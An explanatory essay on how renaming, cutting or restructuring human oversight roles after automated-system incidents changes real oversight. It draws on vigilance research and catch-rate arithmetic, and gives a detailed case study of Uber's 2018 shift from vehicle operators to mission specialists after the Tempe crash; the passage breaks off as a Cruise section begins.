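# How renaming and reclassifying human oversight roles after AI incidents changes actual oversight

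## What human overseers do, and how a change in their role can be tested

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch the system and can correct or stop it. Companies rely on it for self-driving cars, software that sorts posts and videos, and chatbots, and they give the people who do it many different titles. After a crash or a scandal, a company often changes the overseers' titles, where they sit, who employs them, or how many there are. Such a change may or may not affect what the overseers can catch, and it may also affect who takes the blame when they miss something.

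A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car and brakes when the car fails to slow for a cyclist. When a driverless car stops at traffic cones it cannot interpret, a remote assistant in an office looks through the car's cameras and tells it which side to pass. A content moderator opens a video that users have reported and decides whether it is a threat or a joke. The trust-and-safety department writes the rules that moderators apply. One of its workers might spend a week deciding where a joke about violence becomes a threat, then have engineers adjust the filter that looks for such posts. A red-teamer deliberately attacks a system. Before a company releases a chatbot, for example, she tries to get it to explain how to make a poison and reports any wording that works.

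*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone reviews many outputs and then retrains or redesigns the system. It adds a compliance layer, which enforces laws and contracts. Safety drivers do real-time oversight, while red-teamers and much of trust and safety do systemic oversight. Cuts to systemic oversight are harder to notice, because moderators keep removing posts for months while nobody repairs the filter.

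### Four kinds of change

Companies change these jobs in four ways, and a single announcement can include all of them. They can retitle the role. They can change its duties, for instance by asking the person who watches the road to take notes as well. They can reclassify it, which changes what the role counts as in law, contract or company structure, as when an employee becomes a contractor or a driver becomes an adviser. They can also employ fewer people for the same amount of work.

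If a company renames its safety drivers and changes nothing else, they do the same work in the same seat with the same brake pedal. The new name might still have some effect through motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies theories of work design to oversight jobs, links identifying with the role to seeing one's contribution as meaningful. But that is a slow and indirect way to reduce accidents, and a company that presents a new title as a safety measure should provide some evidence that something else changed too.

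### Six conditions of oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and defines an overseer as effective if and only if they meet four conditions to the degree the setting demands. The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant change to the system or its effects; *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would help; *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive; and *fitting intentions*, wanting to do the job properly.

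Conditions as abstract as these are hard to look up in a staffing record. Six more concrete ones cover much the same ground:

| Condition | What to ask | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the overseer see what the system is doing and where it is going wrong? | Epistemic access |
| Time | Is there long enough between the first sign of an error and the harm? | Epistemic access, causal power |
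| Skill | Does the overseer recognise an error and know the remedy? | Epistemic access |
| Attention | Could an ordinary person keep watching for a whole shift? | Self-control |
| Authority | Can the overseer stop or overrule the system, and does the decision stand? | Causal power |
| Independence | Can the overseer step in without damaging their own pay, targets or job? | Fitting intentions |

Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. A superbly trained moderator who has a few seconds per video still has too little time to judge it. Authority can also be fake, as with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Their example for independence is a hiring manager who must correct unfairness in an AI ranking but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict because the only way to correct the unfairness is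 to invite people who look weaker on paper. They also point out that holding people to account can backfire, since someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. Gaube and colleagues consider the most serious failure to be oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six small programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, but they caught only 28 of 71 silent defects. Beginners caught 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents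 made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This fits the condition that overseers need enough time, but some of the gap is presumably repair work, since a defect counted as caught only once the participant had fixed it.

In 34 of the 43 misses that came with a rating, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a company that reorganises its overseers and then asks them whether they are coping will learn little about what they miss.

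### Why attention fails when errors are rare

Of the six conditions, attention has the longest research record. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for occasional faint signals over long sessions. They missed more signals as the session went on, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth found the decline to be robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that a company is unlikely to improve overseers' attention after an accident if it only gives them a sterner job title and a memo.

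Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe the vigilance decrement as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but say that how to explain it is still an open problem. Klein and Feltmate review three possible explanations: tired watchers become worse at telling a signal from noise, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or stop paying attention for stretches of the session. The explanation matters in practice because a lower penalty for false alarms might help a reluctant watcher but would do nothing for one who is daydreaming.

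People monitor less well when the events they are watching for are rare. In baggage screening, and in breast screening, where perhaps three to five women in a thousand have cancer, people who seldom find a target often miss one when it appears. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes this as the low-prevalence effect. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had twelve volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with gaps of 8 to 92 seconds between the events they had to judge. The volunteers reacted more slowly after longer gaps. The sample was small, but even the longest gap was far shorter than the days a safety driver in a good car may wait.

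People also have less reason to check a machine that is reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and persists despite simple practice. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated system's output and discounting evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about training, at least when it exposes people to the system's actual errors. Both can be right if training helps people catch more errors without eliminating the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of automation bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface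 and how accountable people are for the result.

People seem to monitor automation more closely after it fails, but only briefly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put drivers in a simulator with an automated car that failed. Trust dropped at once and then recovered fully, and the extra monitoring was brief. In the programming experiment, people caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those numbers are small, and when Dissanayake and colleagues pooled all the tasks, the catch rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). Even so, overseers may be unusually alert in the weeks after a crash, so if a company changes their roles then, good early results may have nothing to do with the change.

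### The arithmetic of catching errors

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error *L* times per mile and its overseer catches a share *p* of these errors. The rate of uncaught errors is then

*L*(1 − *p*) per mile.

In a hypothetical example, a car makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles. If its safety driver catches 99% of these errors, there is one uncaught error per 100,000 miles. If the driver catches 95%, there is one per 20,000 miles. The four-percentage-point drop makes uncaught errors five times as frequent, because the share missed rises from 1% to 5%.

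If the software improves tenfold, to one error per 10,000 miles, and the driver still catches 99% of errors, uncaught errors would fall to one per million miles. But if the driver watches less because there is less to do, and catches only 90%, the rate is one per 100,000 miles, the same as before the improvement. At 80% it is one per 50,000 miles, twice the original rate. Given the research on attention, we shouldn't assume that *p* stays constant as *L* falls. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* formally models this tension for people who work with AI. As the AI gets better, they have less incentive to make an effort, and a high-performing algorithm can produce worse combined results than a weaker one.

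Removing the overseer sets *p*, the catch rate, to zero. If the overseer had been catching 99% of errors, the system must then make one-hundredth as many errors for the number that get through to stay the same.

Adding a second overseer can greatly reduce the number of missed errors if the two fail independently. In Cymek's textbook example, if one inspector finds 70% of faults, two who work independently find 91% between them (1 − 0.3²), and three find 97.3%. In the driving example, two people who each catch 95% of errors and fail independently would let through one error in 400, or one per 400,000 miles. If the second person misses half of what the first one missed, one error gets through per 40,000 miles. If both miss exactly the same errors, perhaps because they depend on the same misleading screen, the second person adds no protection and the rate stays at one per 20,000 miles.

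Real pairs tend to fall somewhere in between, because each person knows the other is there. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared a monitoring task and expected only the team's result to count found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even combined, a pair's result was no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, the pair's advantage returned. In Cymek's study of people who searched images for rare targets one after the other, second inspectors who could see the first one's marks spent less time searching, but the pairs still found more than solo inspectors did. Cutting two watchers to one can therefore reduce detection anywhere from not at all to a great deal, depending on whether anyone was checking each person's work.

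All of this is hard to apply from outside a company, because crash records reflect only the product *L*(1 − *p*). If crashes fall after a company reorganises its overseers, either the overseers or the software may have improved. One way to measure *p* directly is to plant errors and count how many the overseers find. Airports already do something similar when they insert fake threats into X-ray images, though chiefly so that screeners see targets more often. Such a test has to be large. With 100 planted errors, an overseer who catches 99% of errors misses about one and an overseer who catches 95% misses about five, and luck can easily hide that difference.

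### Driver assistance, high automation and remote work

In cars, the overseer's job depends on the machine's job. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (the human does everything) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere). Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. *Advanced driver assistance*, by Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that a Level 2 system can steer and control speed together for long periods, but the driver must keep monitoring the road and remains responsible. A Level 4 system does the entire driving task without a driver's input, but only in certain places or conditions. The level describes what the maker designed the system to do, so observers cannot infer it from who is in the car. Someone in the front seat may be the driver of a Level 2 car or the safety driver of a Level 4 car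 under test, and may do much the same thing all day in either.

Mueller reports that IIHS found no reduction in crashes for cars with partial automation (Level 2) over similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. That would be expected if drivers paid less attention and this offset the system's benefit. The finding does not prove this, because the cars that IIHS (2024) studied were five to eleven years old and the researchers could not tell whether the system was on at the time of a crash. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) gives direct evidence of inattention. Drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than when they drove unassisted.

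The same research shows why before-and-after figures need careful reading. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, a larger drop than with automatic braking alone. But the extra benefit was just as large on slow roads, where the system offers little, and the differences were greatest in the dark. The cars with the system were also more likely to have better headlights, which may explain some of the extra benefit.

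The evidence for Level 4 is different. Mueller cites a 2026 IIHS study in which Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. At this level, *L* is evidently low enough that nobody needs to sit at the wheel. This result is not directly comparable with the Level 2 result, because the Level 2 studies compared cars with similar cars, while this one compared robotaxis with human drivers in general.

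People still support driverless cars remotely, and SAE distinguishes two ways they can do it. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and depends on a fast, steady video link. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice ("go round the cones on the left") and the car does the driving. A one-second delay is dangerous in remote driving but usually harmless in remote assistance. However, an assistant who waits for the car to request help can only help with problems the car has detected. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian and doesn't request help, that assistant's catch rate for the error is zero, however skilled the person is. Replacing a safety driver with a remote assistant therefore changes which errors a human can catch, as well as how many.

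### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. When an error gets through, the operator takes the moral and legal blame, even though they may have had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation. Elish opens with the Uber safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, but one of her main cases is much older.

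On March 28, 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling water. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained through it. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also could not read the level of the cooling water directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

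Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but she objects to what the public was told. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident mainly to human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident. The managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe and the designers of the control room got far less attention. Of the six conditions, information was the one the operators lacked most.

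The concept needs limits, or any blame that falls on an operator would confirm it. Elish makes two claims about each case: the person had limited control, and the person took the blame anyway. Evidence can refute either one. Elish herself offers a counterexample to the second, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a newspaper headline blamed a computer mistake. She suggests that this was partly due to timing, since the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. The first claim fails if the operator could see the danger, had time and authority to act, was doing a job at which an ordinary person could stay attentive, and did nothing. Sterz and colleagues would call that person morally responsible,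 since they treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as together enough for responsibility. In many real cases, the operator did something wrong and the company made it likely, so the test is to compare each party's share of the control with its share of the blame. Headlines are better evidence for Elish's thesis than verdicts are, because she is writing about public perceptions of fault.

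### Three kinds of record

US layoff notices are the first place to look for job cuts. Under the federal WARN Act, employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, and many states publish the notices. Each notice gives the date, the site, the number of people affected and sometimes their job titles. The notices leave out cuts too small to meet the legal thresholds and people who leave and are not replaced. Contract workers are listed under the staffing firm's name, if at all. Because companies choose the job titles, a count of "safety" jobs will miss any that the company has already renamed. The notices also don't show whether somebody else took over the work.

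Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain car crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was in use at the time or shortly before. NHTSA publishes the data, although companies can have crash descriptions withheld as confidential business information. The reports don't count the times an overseer stepped in and prevented a crash, which is the number one would want for *p*. They also omit miles driven, so a company's crashes may have doubled only because its fleet did. IIHS could study Waymo because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Mueller notes that the institute has urged NHTSA to make all fleets report theirs monthly.

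For social media, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report twice a year how many people moderate content in each official EU language. These reports are the best public counts of moderators, and they can be used to track a company through several rounds of cuts. They cover moderation for the EU only. A moderator who works in two languages may be counted under both, so adding up the languages can overstate the total. A headcount also doesn't show how many seconds each moderator has per decision, and a platform can keep the same number of moderators while the number of posts they have to review doubles.

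## Uber: from vehicle operators to mission specialists, 2018

Uber, the ride-hailing company, set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in 2015 to build self-driving cars. It called the people who watched those cars on public roads "vehicle operators". In July 2018, four months after one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, Uber abolished that job and created fewer posts for "mission specialists". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the job as it was before and after the crash, so much of what changed besides the title is on record. Uber had changed the job once before, in autumn 2017, without changing the title.

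### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two vehicle operators. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the "pilot" sat at the wheel, watched the car drive and took over if it did anything unsafe. The "co-pilot" sat beside the pilot, noted odd behaviour by the car, called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the base. Uber dropped the co-pilot during September and October, when it also fitted the cars with a tablet that made note-taking simpler.

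The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that Uber told investigators the move from two operators per car to one was an operational decision that let it run more cars. An unnamed source in Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh*, a reprint of a Quartz article, said that Uber had presented the single operator as a step on the way from two people to none, but had also admitted that it wanted to cut costs.

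The remaining operator had to watch the road and the system, keep both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The co-pilot's job of "tagging" unusual events also fell to the operator, who did it on the tablet. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches, but the operator still had to look away from the road to make them. The NTSB concluded that the tablet had made tagging easier but that the sole operator had more to do than before.

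In Tempe, Uber had 254 operators, 16 supervisors and 40 cars. Teams worked either five 8.5-hour shifts or four 10.5-hour shifts a week. Uber's rules allowed up to ten hours of driving and required a break only after 4.5 hours. Operators complained to managers for months that the work was tedious and solitary and caused exhaustion and complacency, according to CityLab (2018).

Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so managers could check whether operators were watching the road. They seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers found 18 operators in these reviews who had broken the ban on using phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy prescribed dismissal. Uber couldn't say how many recordings its managers had checked, so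 these 18 cases don't show how common phone use was.

Removing the co-pilot also meant that no colleague was in the next seat to see an operator pick up a phone. Of the six conditions of oversight, attention suffered most. The NTSB described the second operator as a reminder of the first one's responsibilities, and concluded that removing this person had made the lack of supervision more harmful.

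### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in a modified Volvo on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had given her a bonus for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed video of her at the wheel.

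Shortly before 10 p.m., Elaine Herzberg, 49, began to push her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where she had been, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, but it trained its operators to expect such crossings, and operators told investigators that they saw them routinely. Uber was therefore relying on the person at the wheel to make up for a foreseeable weakness in the software.

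The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard. The delay was also meant to give the operator a chance to take over, but the alert sounded only at the end of it, 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also set Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated driving system was on. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

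Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. According to Fox News, her lawyers later said that she was looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played. If so, she was distracted by her work rather than by the show.

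The tablet data also mean that the extra work of tagging did not directly cause this crash. The lack of a co-pilot more plausibly contributed, since a second person might have seen Herzberg or objected to the phone.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. A driver who relied on the car's alert had a fifth of a second. Only someone who watched the road continuously could do the job, and research on vigilance suggests that few people can sustain that attention for hours.

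### From 400 operators to 55 specialists

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash but kept paying its operators. *Uber's Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash* (Pullen, 2018) reports that Uber closed its Arizona programme on May 23 and dismissed 300 test drivers there. This figure is higher than the NTSB's count of 254 operators in Tempe, perhaps because it includes supervisors and office staff.

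In July, Uber dismissed about 100 more operators, most of them in Pittsburgh, and announced about 55 mission specialist posts. CityLab reported a total reduction from roughly 400 operators to 55, or 86%. The dismissed operators could take severance pay or apply for the new posts, for which they had first priority, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Lays Off Self-Driving Car Safety Drivers in Pittsburgh*. Some had expected to return to their old jobs after retraining, because a June memo had outlined safer testing practices and a return to the road by August.

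An 86% cut in operators does not necessarily weaken oversight if the number of cars also falls. At its peak in early 2018, Uber had about 400 operators for about 200 cars. With two people in each car, 55 specialists could staff at most 27 cars at a time. Uber planned a far smaller programme, so each moving car would have two overseers instead of one, even with fewer overseers in total.

Uber said that the specialists would have more technical training than the operators and would give more feedback to engineers. Smart Cities Dive reported that the new job combined the work of two previously separate teams, one for private test tracks and one for public roads. These changes don't make a person better at noticing a pedestrian, although someone who has seen the car fail on a track may have a better idea of when to distrust it.

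There is little sign that Uber changed the operators' legal classification. Bryan Casey, a legal fellow at Stanford, told CNNMoney that Uber had "gigified" safety, apparently meaning that its safety protocols were less strict than its rivals'. But the Pittsburgh operators were employees with benefits who earned $24 an hour, not gig workers.

One Uber employee who kept his job told CityLab that he doubted Uber had let the right people go. ATG's leaders remained, and Uber had not dismissed any of the engineers who might have been responsible for the software. With the same leaders, he said, "we're going to have the same problems". By the end of the year, Uber had partly addressed this criticism by hiring experienced safety managers from outside.

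Even Uber still described the job in the old terms after changing the title. Uber ATG's *Public Safety Officials and First Responders' Guide* (2019) called mission specialists "trained safety drivers".

### The new role and the six conditions

Uber commissioned an external review of its safety culture and carried out an internal one. By the time it returned to public roads in December 2018, it had changed much more than the title. The following comparison comes from the NTSB's two reports:

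| | Vehicle operator, March 2018 | Mission specialist, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in each car | One | Two |
| Duties at the wheel | Watch the road, take over, tag events | Watch the road, take over |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Check on attention | Occasional review of recordings | Live camera with an alert and a report to the supervisor |
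| Initial training | At least three weeks | At least three weeks, with new modules and yearly recertification |
| Health checks | Drug tests required but often not done | Medical examination, drug tests before hiring and at random |
| Operational safety | Under the head of operations | Under a separate safety department |
| Highest test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

In principle, attention improved the most. The new camera system sounded a chime when the specialist at the wheel had looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Similar feedback reduced the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments. The shorter stints should help too, although attention tends to decline well before two hours have passed.

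In the Tempe crash, Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the car could still have stopped if she had braked fully about two seconds before impact. If the chime had sounded after she had looked down for three seconds, she would have had about one second to look up, understand what she saw and brake. A chime after four seconds would have come too late for her to prevent the collision, though she might have made it less severe.

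A chime would probably have helped more earlier in the trip. In the three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times, seven times for at least three seconds. On the first lap, on the same stretch of road, one glance lasted 26.5 seconds. A supervisor who received reports of these glances could have taken her off the road before the car hit Herzberg. The system detects only where people look, so a specialist who daydreams with her eyes on the road will not trigger it.

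The second person could catch errors that the first missed, though how much this helped depends on how independently the two watched. The NTSB describes the specialist in the passenger seat as a redundant monitor who also tagged events. In Uber ATG's handbook, the co-pilot monitors the system and annotates its behaviour on a laptop, while the pilot concentrates solely on safe operation. A co-pilot cannot watch the road while typing. The handbook's listed ways to switch to manual driving are also all controls at the driver's seat, such as the pedals and the steering wheel. The co-pilot could therefore prevent a crash mainly by warning the pilot, which may be why the new training covered communication between the two.

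The person at the wheel had more time to intervene, mainly because the cars drove more slowly. The NTSB calculated that the Volvo needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph under full braking. With the same braking, it would stop from 25 mph in about 1.2 seconds and travel about 23 feet instead of 70. The slower speed would have helped the old operators just as much under their old title. The pilot also no longer had to look away to do tagging, which may have saved a little more time.

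The extra training dealt with skill, but the NTSB ruled out Vasquez's driving experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. The old course had lasted at least three weeks and included practice on a closed track with motorised dummies as pedestrians. The new course added material on fatigue, distraction and emergency manoeuvres, and operators who became specialists had to complete at least 30 more hours. Lessons on distraction are relevant to what went wrong in Tempe, but the research on automation complacency gives little reason to expect instruction alone to help much.

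The stricter medical and drug checks may likewise have made the new workforce safer in general without dealing with the failure that prompted the reform. They were sensible for people who supervise a two-ton machine, and Uber had neglected them so badly that nobody asked Vasquez to take a drug test even after the crash. But the NTSB found no evidence that drugs or fatigue had impaired her.

Mission specialists had slightly better information than vehicle operators. Uber taught them about the limits of both its own system and Volvo's, and it removed the one-second delay during which the old system had detected an emergency but did not alert the operator. Their authority over the car was the same, since vehicle operators could already take over by braking or steering. Uber did add a procedure for any ATG employee to report a safety concern and request that testing stop. That could matter when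 a problem affects the whole fleet rather than one car, provided that managers grant the requests.

Before the crash, ATG had no operational safety division. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. Afterwards Uber created a separate safety department, moved the operational safety and training teams into it and made them independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. This gave safety managers more freedom to object to a testing plan. The specialists gained less independence, because they still depended on Uber for their jobs and a camera now reported their lapses. Uber told investigators that it used the camera system for coaching. Whether specialists saw it as coaching would depend on how Uber treated those who often set off the chime.

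The most important change was putting a second specialist in the car, and Uber could also have reversed it without breaking any rule. Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance called for a second person only above 25 mph, and a company could apply to use one driver even at those speeds if it presented an enhanced training plan. Uber resumed testing at no more than 25 mph, so using a second specialist was its own choice, as removing the co-pilot had been in 2017.

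### After the restart

Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph and without passengers. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system drove. The new software could brake immediately in an emergency, even when braking could only reduce the impact. It also kept its record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

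Uber ran a simulation of the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it, which prevented the collision. Uber was testing its own software on a crash it had studied closely, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other situations. If the result is right, the car would have avoided Herzberg even if Vasquez had kept looking at her phone.

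Crash figures cannot isolate the effect of the new role because Uber reduced the error rate, *L*, and probably raised the catch rate, *p*, at the same time. It also drove far less and on an easier route.

Uber's earlier record shows how few crashes there would have been to compare. From September 2016 to the Tempe crash, Uber logged 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and a pedestrian vandalised it in two. The test car struck something in only the remaining two, or three in about 18 months counting Tempe. With a tenth as much driving over the next 18 months and no improvement in safety, Uber could have expected about 0.3 such incidents, so even a perfect record would have been almost no evidence of improvement.

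In one of the two earlier collisions, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car. The operator may well have prevented something much worse, but the event was still counted as a crash. The published crash totals also don't separate the months with two operators from the months with one, so they cannot show whether the change in 2017 led to more crashes.

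Uber could have provided better evidence by using the new cameras to publish how often specialists looked away per hour of driving. Outsiders could then have seen whether attention was improving and whether it declined towards the end of a two-hour stint. Uber does not appear to have released such figures. The NTSB saw documents showing that Uber was carrying out its drug tests. It was more cautious about the other changes, saying that adding a second operator and live monitoring "begins to address" the deficiencies in oversight.

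When investigators visited in May 2019, Uber was also introducing a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks, and expected to need four or five years to complete it. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete the system. In December 2020, long before it was due to be finished, Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another self-driving company. NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in 2021, too late to cover Uber's mission specialists.

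### Who was held responsible

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her. It also listed contributing factors: Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency; Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona had not supervised testing sufficiently. An order the governor had issued that month required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to confirm to the state in writing that they met certain legal requirements. This requirement did not apply to Uber, because it kept an operator in the car.

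Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He wrote that Vasquez had grown complacent after completing the same route so often without trouble, and that Uber had also been complacent in removing the second person when testing seemed to be going well. On this view, the managers made the same mistake as the operator, although they had time to think about their decision and it affected the whole fleet.

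The NTSB does not determine legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. The decision on criminal charges fell to Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, because the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber. In her letter of March 4, 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. She also said that the police should investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019). Her decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture.

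On September 15, 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on July 28, 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

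Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test, but only Vasquez was prosecuted. Whether this makes her a moral crumple zone depends on how much control she had. With a clear view, enough time and working brakes, she had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and she chose to stream a show. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, removed her partner and not watched the recordings. The NTSB's account divides responsibility between her and Uber in roughly this way. The criminal case against Vasquez alone fits Elish's idea better.

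*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It classifies the car as Level 3, meaning the system drives but a person must take over on request, while the NTSB thought Uber was aiming for Level 4. If Vasquez's only duty had been to respond to a request, a fifth of a second would have been too little. But Uber's rules required her to watch the road the whole time, and an operator who did so would have had several seconds to respond. Her duty came from those rules and from her place at the wheel, regardless of the level the engineers intended.

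The same reasoning suggests that the new title would not have protected a mission specialist after another crash. Pennsylvania's guidance required a "safety driver" in the driver's seat who could take immediate control, whatever the company called that person. A specialist at the wheel had the same basic duty as Vasquez and fewer excuses for neglecting it. Vasquez had signed a general agreement to follow Uber's driver policies, but Uber had no record that she had acknowledged the phone policy itself. Specialists acknowledged the phone and disciplinary policies individually. They also had no tagging to do at the wheel, so they would have had difficulty blaming the tablet for looking away from the road.

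The new arrangements might also have exposed other people to blame. Once the camera system had reported a specialist's repeated glances at a phone, a supervisor would have found it harder to claim ignorance, and a court might have asked why the specialist was still driving. A co-pilot who saw the phone and said nothing could have faced questions too. No court had to decide any of this, so how a judge or jury would have divided the blame is a guess.

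## Cruise: the safety organisation rebuilt after the 2023 pedestrian crash

Cruise, a self-driving company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, opened a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in September 2021. On October 2, 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The car had only remote assistants, unlike Uber's car in Tempe, whose operator had a brake pedal.

Most of the evidence comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and attached a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM,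 and that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

### The crash and the dragging

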